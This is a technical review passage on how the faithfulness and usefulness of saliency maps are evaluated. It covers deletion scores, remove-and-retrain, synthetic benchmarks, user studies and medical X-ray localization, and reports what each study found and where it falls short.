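*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) showed how much the replacement value can change a test's result. The study used a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and combines them using weights called attention, to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers removed patches by filling them with black, white or the scan's own lowest intensity, or by blocking attention to them so that they dropped out of the computation. The table gives deletion scores,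 where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, combines attention weights with gradients.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

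With black patches, the maps are hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With patches left out, Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this difference to artifacts from fixed replacement values, since their "black" and "white" lay outside the range of intensities in the scans, and they recommend leaving patches out. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also swap ranks from column to column, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in the maps' advantage over the random order is the stronger finding.

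HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM, but this doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, which covers only convolutional networks with one fully connected layer at the end. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with patches left out rose from 0.336 to 0.475, so most of its advantage over a random order came from class information. The study used one network, which classified only 57 percent of its 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. The evidence for sensitivity to the replacement value is stronger, because the network and the maps stayed the same throughout.

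Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores, and recommend the result partly for its "sharper, boundary-aligned explanations". To discourage shortcuts at the level of single pixels, they remove whole regions and vary the region size during training. This is a sensible precaution, because training on a score rewards maps for exploiting its weaknesses as much as for showing the evidence the network uses. After training on these scores, doing well on the same test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would be for a method designed without the test.

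### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues used their observation about retraining to build a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test photograph and replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average color. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and measure its accuracy. If the ranking is good, the replaced pixels are the ones a network needs, so accuracy should fall steeply.

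The first test used artificial data with 16 numbers per example, of which only four carried information, and a ranking that put the useless numbers first. Removing the numbers in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the numbers were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

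They then compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photograph collections, training five ResNet-50 networks on each altered version. The table gives the average percent accuracy after they replaced 90 percent of the pixels. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad computes gradient maps for many noisy copies of a photograph, but it takes their variance instead of their average.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 (dishes) |
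|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| GBP | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Removing the pixels that GBP ranked highest generally reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. On the bird photographs, the difference was more than 21 points. Hooker and colleagues wrote that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but this isn't quite right for GBP. When they removed only 10 percent of the pixels, GBP did slightly better than random on all three datasets, by 1.6 points on the birds and less on the others.

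GBP failed this test, but so did the gradient map and integrated gradients. One likely reason is that neighboring pixels resemble each other. If a map highlights thin lines or scattered points, removing those pixels leaves neighbors with almost the same information, while removing a solid region removes the neighbors too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a later variant. The bias probably also helped Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues did not test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ranked Grad-CAM among the best methods in a ROAR test on the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

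The pattern of removed pixels can also carry information. On the bird photographs, accuracy for GBP rose from 55.47 percent with half the pixels removed to 59.76 percent with 90 percent removed. Fewer original pixels remained, so the extra accuracy must have come from something else. GBP's lines follow the bird's outline, so a retrained network can probably learn to recognize the outline from the gray pixels.

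A deeper problem, which Hooker and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats only by the water, and a faithful map marks the water. Once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognize hulls, so accuracy hardly drops and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall once all the redundant evidence is gone, and they remove pixels in stages to catch that point. But this measures which pixels any network of the same design could use, while a saliency map is supposed to show which pixels a particular network did use. ROAR is therefore weak evidence against GBP. Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, which did not retrain the network, had ranked GBP above the gradient. In ROAR, GBP was ahead of the gradient at every level of removal on the dishes,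 but only up to 70 percent on the birds and up to 30 percent on ImageNet.

### Pictures with a known answer

On ordinary photographs, a low localization score may be due to the method or to the network. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by constructing data in which only a certain region gives the network the right answer, and then confirming that the network answers correctly. A map that misses the region is then wrong, and a program that outlines the most prominent object fails whenever the network uses something else.

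Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a collection of pictures called BAM. They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The 100,000 pictures include every kind of object in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 percent to 9.7, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5. Replacing the scenes with gray had the opposite effect. The two networks therefore use different parts of the same picture.

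A faithful method should mark the dog much more strongly for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim measured this by

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

where G is the average saliency of the object's pixels, and MCS stands for model contrast score. If the dog's pixels average 0.6 for one network and 0.2 for the other, the score is 0.4. Subtracting is important because a method that gives every pixel a score of zero would otherwise look excellent on the scene network.

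Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. In a related series of scene networks, the researchers varied how useful a dog was for naming the scene. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut the accuracy for that scene from 97 to 78 percent. When it appeared in all ten scenes, removing it cut the accuracy only from 95 to 93 percent. Grad-CAM's score for the dog fell as the dog became less important, but GBP's maps barely changed and the dog's edges stayed visible.

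The gradient map had low contrast but did well in two other tests. In one, Yang and Kim counted how often a method gave the irrelevant dog less saliency than the patch of scene it covered. In the other, they adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a picture hardly changed the network's output. Most methods still marked this dog much more strongly than the background it replaced, in over 80 percent of pictures. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the gradient map, while GBP, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM all highlighted the dog clearly.

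### Questions about colored shapes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures, each showing 3 to 10 objects on a gray surface. To answer "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the network has to use that sphere. The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to each object. The simpler part of the benchmark has 39,761 such questions about 10,000 pictures, and the network answered 98.2 percent correctly.

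Arras and colleagues measured the share of a map's total saliency that falls on the object in question. The energy-based pointing game uses the same ratio, but they computed it with an exact outline of the object and a network that should be using that object.

| Map | Average share on the right object |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
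| GBP | 0.58 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |

Grad-CAM and DeconvNet were by far the worst. Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor result to its averaging, which dilutes the gradient. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably also spreads saliency over the neighbors of a small object.

GBP does better here than in BAM, and the winning version of LRP uses mainly positive contributions, even though Sixt and colleagues had found that the output of such rules barely depends on the class. The task seems to explain these results. In an image classifier, the layers below the top process the photograph the same way whichever class is being explained. In this network, the question enters partway through and affects which units become active, so a method that only follows active units can find the right object without distinguishing between the possible answers. The benchmark tests whether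 a method finds the relevant object, but it is a weak test of whether the method can explain why the answer was "metal" and not "rubber".

Two further facts make the ranking less secure. Samek had helped to develop LRP. Arras and colleagues also chose the version of each method that scored highest on the benchmark itself. They report this openly and did it for every method, but it hides how sensitive some methods are to their settings, which a user without outlines can't tune in this way. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with the average color as its baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one.

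The test also assumes that the network uses only the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues repeated it with only color questions, because the answer to a question such as "What color is the large cube?" can be found only on the cube. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, which supports the assumption.

### Rules with more than one object

BAM and the simple CLEVR-XAI questions mostly involve networks that rely on one region. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, studied what happens when a network combines several. Their pictures are black, 64 by 64 pixels, and can contain any combination of a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, each in a random place. They labeled the pictures by seven rules. One simple rule gives the label 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. A complex one uses the large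 box to decide the label when the small box is present, and the letter when the small box is absent. They trained a small convolutional network on each rule and confirmed, on new pictures with every combination of objects, that each network had learned its rule almost perfectly.

A method succeeds on a picture if more than half of its total saliency falls on the objects that matter. For the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient map, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and GBP did not. Every method did worse on the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM, which had done reasonably well on the simple rules, dropped further. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a viewer couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

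The black background may partly explain the ranking. With a black baseline, integrated gradients can assign saliency only to the white objects, while a gradient map also scatters speckle over the empty area. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, all methods fell far short of the threshold in their worst cases, even with simple rules.

The complex rules also show a limit of saliency maps in general. If the network answers 0 because a box is missing, the map has no pixels to highlight for that reason. Kim and colleagues' scoring marks the objects that are present, so a method can score well without showing that the missing box affected the answer.

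### Photographs in a grid

Grid-based pointing games use real photographs and real classifiers. One such game puts four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, computes a map for each class, and measures the share of the saliency in the matching tile. The four shares of a map add up to 100 percent, so a method that gives the same map for all four classes averages 25 percent. GBP should average close to that, because its map hardly changes with the class.

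Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of espresso and baboon photographs work like a two-tile grid. With an ordinary ResNet-18, neither GBP nor the gradient map singled out one photograph. Grad-CAM should do better because its map depends on the class.

However, a grid doesn't fully determine which region the network uses, because the late layers combine information from all four tiles. The score for "dog" can depend on a neighboring tile, and a faithful map would then score below 100 percent. Ruling this out requires cutting the connections between tiles inside the network, which makes it a different network from the one people use.

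### How far the results carry

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but that passing doesn't guarantee it will work on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues similarly treat their scores as a rough upper limit on how well a method would do in practice. The drop with stadium backgrounds supports both views, so GBP's failure in BAM is more informative than LRP's success in CLEVR-XAI.

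A method can fail one of these tests and do well on another. Grad-CAM came out best in BAM but near the bottom in CLEVR-XAI. Yang and Kim's objects in BAM took up a third to a half of the scene's size, and their main score compares two networks, so a coarse blob lowers it little. In CLEVR-XAI the objects are often small and close together, and any saliency outside the outline lowers the map's score. The BAM result is therefore more useful for judging whether Grad-CAM can show that a network used the dog or the bedroom than whether it can show which of two adjacent spheres the network used.

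Networks trained on ordinary photographs also rarely follow a single rule. A classifier may use a boat's hull, the horizon and the water to different degrees, which no outline can show. Constructed tests are good at catching methods that mark things a network ignores, but they can't establish what the correct map of an ordinary photograph would look like.

### When localization improves and faithfulness may not

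If localization and faithfulness are separate properties, one should be able to improve without the other. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found a mild case of this by changing the shape of the patches in RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records the class probability. The insertion and deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, improved throughout, but the pointing game score, which measures localization, improved only with large patches.

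*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) provides the opposite case. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumor on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained it once in the usual way and once with the added goal that the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped scan should match the original scan's map, cropped or flipped the same way. The training didn't use radiologists' tumor outlines, so the researchers could use them to score the maps.

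| Measure | Usual training | Consistent maps | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Saliency inside the tumor | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |

Region removal works like deletion but takes out whole segments of the scan, ranked by their average saliency. Both localization scores improved, while one of the faithfulness scores improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localization and faithfulness separately, and that a gain in one doesn't establish a gain in the other.

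The evidence supports that conclusion but not a stronger one, because the study used only one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed. The changes of 0.05 in insertion and deletion are smaller than the spread of about 0.07 between the five groups of patients, so faithfulness may not have changed. The deletion and insertion scores also come from two different networks. If the added goal made the network less sensitive to missing pixels in general, its probabilities would fall more slowly regardless of the order in which pixels were removed. Testing each network with pixels removed in random order would separate this effect from the quality of the maps.

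The dataset also shows why better localization can't establish which pixels a network uses. Earlier work had found that parts of these scans without the tumor can be enough to predict its type, because the choice of slice and the visible anatomy indicate the type. Both networks classified more than 94 percent of pituitary tumors correctly, yet the maps' highest point fell on the tumor in only 7.13 percent of scans after the usual training and 12.67 percent with the added goal. Grad-CAM may be highlighting the wrong place, or the networks may be recognizing these tumors by something else in the scan.

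## Whether the maps help people find errors and disease

A faithful saliency map may not help the person looking at it, while an unfaithful one may occasionally help, for instance by drawing attention to an object the person had overlooked. Some researchers have therefore compared how well people do tasks that have a right answer, such as spotting a classifier's mistakes or rejecting a faulty network, with and without the maps.

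### Judging a classifier's answers

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay people and 11 machine learning experts judge the answers of a ResNet-34 that labels 73.31 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Of the lay people, 161 saw photographs from all of ImageNet's classes, and 159 saw photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. For each photograph, they were given the network's label and confidence score and said whether the label was right. Everyone answered 40 questions, of which the researchers counted 30. The other ten were easy questions that checked whether people were following the instructions.

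Each lay user worked with one of five displays throughout:

- the label and confidence score alone
- the same with a Grad-CAM map
- the same with a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that makes the network as confident as possible
- the same with a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the most conspicuous object and doesn't consult the classifier
- the same with three training photographs of the predicted class, chosen because the network's last convolutional layer responds to them most similarly

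The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions per user:

| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map didn't differ significantly in how much they helped people, and the similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the object detector. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs than with the label and confidence alone.

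These percentages depend on an unusual mix of photographs. The network labeled a third correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had imperceptibly altered the remaining third to make the network mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, more than any group achieved on the dog photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also weighted the results for the unaltered photographs by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, which made the maps look more useful on ImageNet. The classifier alone, with a fixed confidence threshold for accepting its labels, was right 80.79 percent of the time. People who saw the label and confidence were right 84.79 percent of the time, and the best group with a heat map reached 88.77 percent. All three heat-map groups, including the one with the object detector, beat the classifier by roughly six to eight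 percentage points. The object detector's map ignores the classifier and can't show why it is wrong, so part of the benefit probably came from something else, such as directing people's attention to the object. The object detector's users also tended to reject labels more often than the others.

On the dog images, the classifier alone scored 81.14 percent after the same weighting, and people shown the confidence score or a heat map did worse. Most lay people can't tell similar breeds apart, and highlighting a patch of fur doesn't help them do so. Only the group shown similar photographs did better than the classifier, at 82.88 percent.

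Heat maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. In one example, the network labeled a bee eater, a colorful bird, as a lorikeet, a small parrot. A map covering the bird fits either label. Photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks, so a person can see the mistake without knowing anything about the network.

The main study left out the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP because their maps had seemed too noisy in a pilot study to be useful. That is a sensible reason to exclude them from a study of usefulness, but it means the results cover only methods whose maps had already been judged legible. The main study did not include GBP either.

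### Localization scores and people's decisions

Nguyen and colleagues also used this experiment to check the scores that researchers use in place of tests with people. They scored the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps for 150 photographs from each collection, all of which the network had labeled correctly, using the pointing game, intersection over union (IoU) and weakly supervised localization. They then correlated each score with how often people had judged the same photographs correctly.

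For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. The highest of these accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. For every other combination of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often decided correctly even when the map barely overlapped with the object.

Two features of the design weaken this result. On average, only about two users judged each photograph with each display, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very imprecise, which pushes any correlation toward zero. The network was also right about all of these photographs, so the correct decision was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore can't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch a mistake, which is the more important use. Still, this study doesn't support researchers who cite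 a high localization score as a sign of usefulness.

Nguyen and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which highlighting words or values improved people's decisions about film reviews, fake hotel reviews and the risk of low blood oxygen. They also cite a finding that such highlights make people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it is right. Their own users showed the same tendency, except those given the object detector. This tendency helps when the model is usually right and does harm otherwise.

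### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the researchers planted four kinds of fault and checked whether the maps revealed them. They then asked 54 people to judge a whole network, rather than single answers, as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

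| Planted fault | What the maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | background marked | unsure, median ratings 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong training labels | little difference | rejected the network, mostly because of its predictions |
| Top layer's weights replaced | little difference with GBP, DeconvNet and some forms of LRP | rejected the network because of its predictions |
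| Unfamiliar inputs | similar-looking maps | rejected the network because of its predictions |

To test whether the maps reveal a shortcut, the researchers trained a network on images that placed every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty forests 97 percent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare each method's map with an ideal one that marks only the background. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, the gradient 0.62 and guided backpropagation 0.58. Scores against a second reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but that reference was weighted by the method's own map of the empty background, so each method was partly compared with itself. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the second reference and only 0.075 on the ideal one.

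To test whether maps reveal wrong labels, researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels. Maps of a mislabeled picture had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99 with maps from a network that had learned the correct label for it. This is unsurprising if both networks rely on the same bird in the picture, but one answers "bird" and the other answers "dog". A map shows only where the evidence is, so it misses an error in how the network links that evidence to an answer.

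For the unfamiliar inputs in the map comparison, the researchers fed small pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things. GBP's maps from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet had an SSIM of 0.80 with its maps from a network trained on clothes. The gradient's maps had a lower SSIM of 0.57, and their pixel rankings had almost no correlation (−0.002). A viewer comparing the gradient maps by eye would see a resemblance that the pixel rankings don't support.

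The testers gave a normal network median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods, so the maps seem to have lowered their opinion of the network with the shortcut. Most of them also said that this network's maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the network. The other three faults produced wrong predictions, which the testers could recognize because they knew something about dogs. The paper acknowledges that people might rely more on the maps in a field where they have no prior knowledge.

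### Shortcuts that nobody has warned about

A saliency map can mark a planted background even when the network doesn't rely on it. For example, a method that draws edges would mark a bamboo forest for any network, because the forest has plenty of edges. Testing for this requires a second network that ignores the planted signal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such pairs of networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other pictures changed the answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

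The table gives the SSIM scores for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Better | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map and the tag alone | higher | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the tag alone | lower | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of an X-ray without the tag | lower | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

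GBP marked the tag best when the network relied on it. This result, in the first row, supports Yona and Greenfeld, who had questioned the view that GBP is less suitable for debugging than the gradient. But GBP also came closest to marking the tag when the network ignored it, which would be a false alarm. The other methods had the same problem. On the dog photographs, for example, the gradient's maps matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network with the shortcut (0.71).

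The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. GBP's maps from the two networks were very similar, so the engineer would get no warning from them. The other methods' maps differed more, but the difference may not be due to the shortcut, because Binder and colleagues had shown that SSIM also gives noisy maps low scores. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

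Adebayo and colleagues then repeated the recommendation task with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. One group saw SmoothGrad maps and another saw the most influential training pictures. A third group used TCAV, which measures how much a concept that the user names, such as stripes, affects a class. The control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5:

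| Display | Normal network, uninformed | Shortcut network, uninformed | Shortcut network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV users who had been told about the shortcut rejected the network that had it. SmoothGrad users were somewhat more doubtful than the control group, but telling them about the shortcut didn't lower their median rating further. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it, chooses a picture that contains it, and generates the map for the class associated with it. An engineer who suspects the tag could also cover it and see whether the prediction changes, without using a map.

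*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score that applies to every type of explanation when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, but not whether a person would notice it, and the studies with testers give little reason to think they would.

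### Chest X-rays with expert outlines

In medicine, experts often outline the disease on a scan, and a misleading map can affect a patient. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which a radiology journal published in 2021. One collection had outlines of pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse, and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia.

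They scored localization by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of pixels inside the outline that the map marks. If a map marks 50 pixels and 40 of them fall inside a 100-pixel outline, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Lowering the threshold for marking a pixel raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve summarizes performance across all thresholds. For a map with random scores, it is about equal to the fraction of the picture that the outline covers.

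As a baseline, they averaged all the expert outlines from the training and validation X-rays into one fixed map and used it for every patient. For a stronger comparison, they trained networks directly on the outlines or boxes, using a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
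| Fixed average of expert outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. It was the only method that beat the fixed average, which contains no information about the individual patient.

XRAI also failed the randomization test on both collections. Arun and colleagues ran the cascading version of the test on an Inception v3. A method passed if its maps of one X-ray before and after the model's weights were randomized were less similar than its maps of two different X-rays typically are.

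| Method | Beats the fixed average | Passes randomization, pneumothorax | Passes randomization, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |
| GBP | no | yes | yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | no | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | no | no | no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no | no | yes |

A hospital that chose the method with the best overlap would therefore have chosen one whose maps changed too little when the network lost everything it had learned.

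GBP's pass is consistent with the earlier randomization tests, because Arun and colleagues judged each method only after randomizing every layer. GBP's maps change once the lowest layers are random, so this scoring can't detect that they ignore the upper ones. On the study's pneumonia X-rays, GBP's maps from a trained network overlapped with the boxes no better than its maps from a random network.

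Arun and colleagues also wanted maps to stay similar when they trained the same design of network twice. XRAI did best, with SSIMs of 0.643 and 0.836 on the two collections, and SmoothGrad did worst, with 0.176 and 0.270. Stability is convenient for doctors, but an edge detector would score 1 on this test because its output doesn't depend on the network. Two networks of the same design can learn to use different evidence, and a faithful method should then give different maps.

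Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2022) compared seven widely used methods with human clinicians instead of a fixed average. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the maps did worse than the clinicians and may not be ready for routine use. Human performance is a fair upper limit for localization, since two radiologists rarely draw exactly the same outline. But clinicians mark the disease even when the network relied on something else, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the maps are wrong.

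Disease is even harder to locate in three-dimensional scans. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 saliency maps from a ResNet that takes whole scans as input. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none highlighted its core. The paper promotes a competing type of network, so its researchers had little incentive to optimize these maps.

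None of these scores measures whether doctors diagnose better. Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which adding saliency maps to the model's predictions gave clinicians no further improvement. Eye specialists in another study they cite rated GBP highly, but surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* were less satisfied with saliency maps than with any other kind of explanation.

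### What overlap with an outline can mean

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest to drain the air. A tube in an X-ray therefore implies a pneumothorax, and much of it may lie outside the expert's outline. Arun and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their study. A network that relies on the tube could label many X-rays correctly and still miss patients whom nobody has treated yet. Suppose that three methods explain such a network and also a network that uses the lung itself:

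| What the method marks | Network uses the lung | Network uses the tube |
|---|---|---|
| What the network uses | high overlap | low overlap |
| Whatever looks abnormal | high overlap | high overlap |
| Scattered pixels | low overlap | low overlap |

A low overlap score is consistent with three of the six cases, and in one of them the map is exactly right and reveals a dangerous network. Rejecting the method for its low score would mean losing that warning. The pneumonia X-rays have similar problems. Arun and colleagues note that a low lung volume or an image from a portable machine suggests a patient in a hospital bed, who may be more likely to have pneumonia, and neither sign lies inside a box.

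A high overlap is just as ambiguous. In the middle row, the radiologist sees the collapsed lung highlighted and has no reason to suspect the tube. Even a faithful method can produce such a map if part of the tube crosses the outline, or if the map is so coarse that one cell covers both. Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network that learned to detect hip fractures from the type of scanner. A scanner can leave traces everywhere in a picture, including on the bone, so a map could highlight the hip while the network was relying on those traces. Their results for the blurred background suggest that maps are poor at revealing this kind of signal.

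Altering the X-ray can separate some of these cases. If removing the tube changes the network's answer and altering the lung doesn't, the network relies on the tube, wherever the map points. The altered picture must stay realistic, because a black patch can itself change the answer, as the breast MRI study found. If the aim is only to show a doctor where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to localize it, as they did with their U-Net and RetinaNet. The output of such a network doesn't explain what a separate classifier used.
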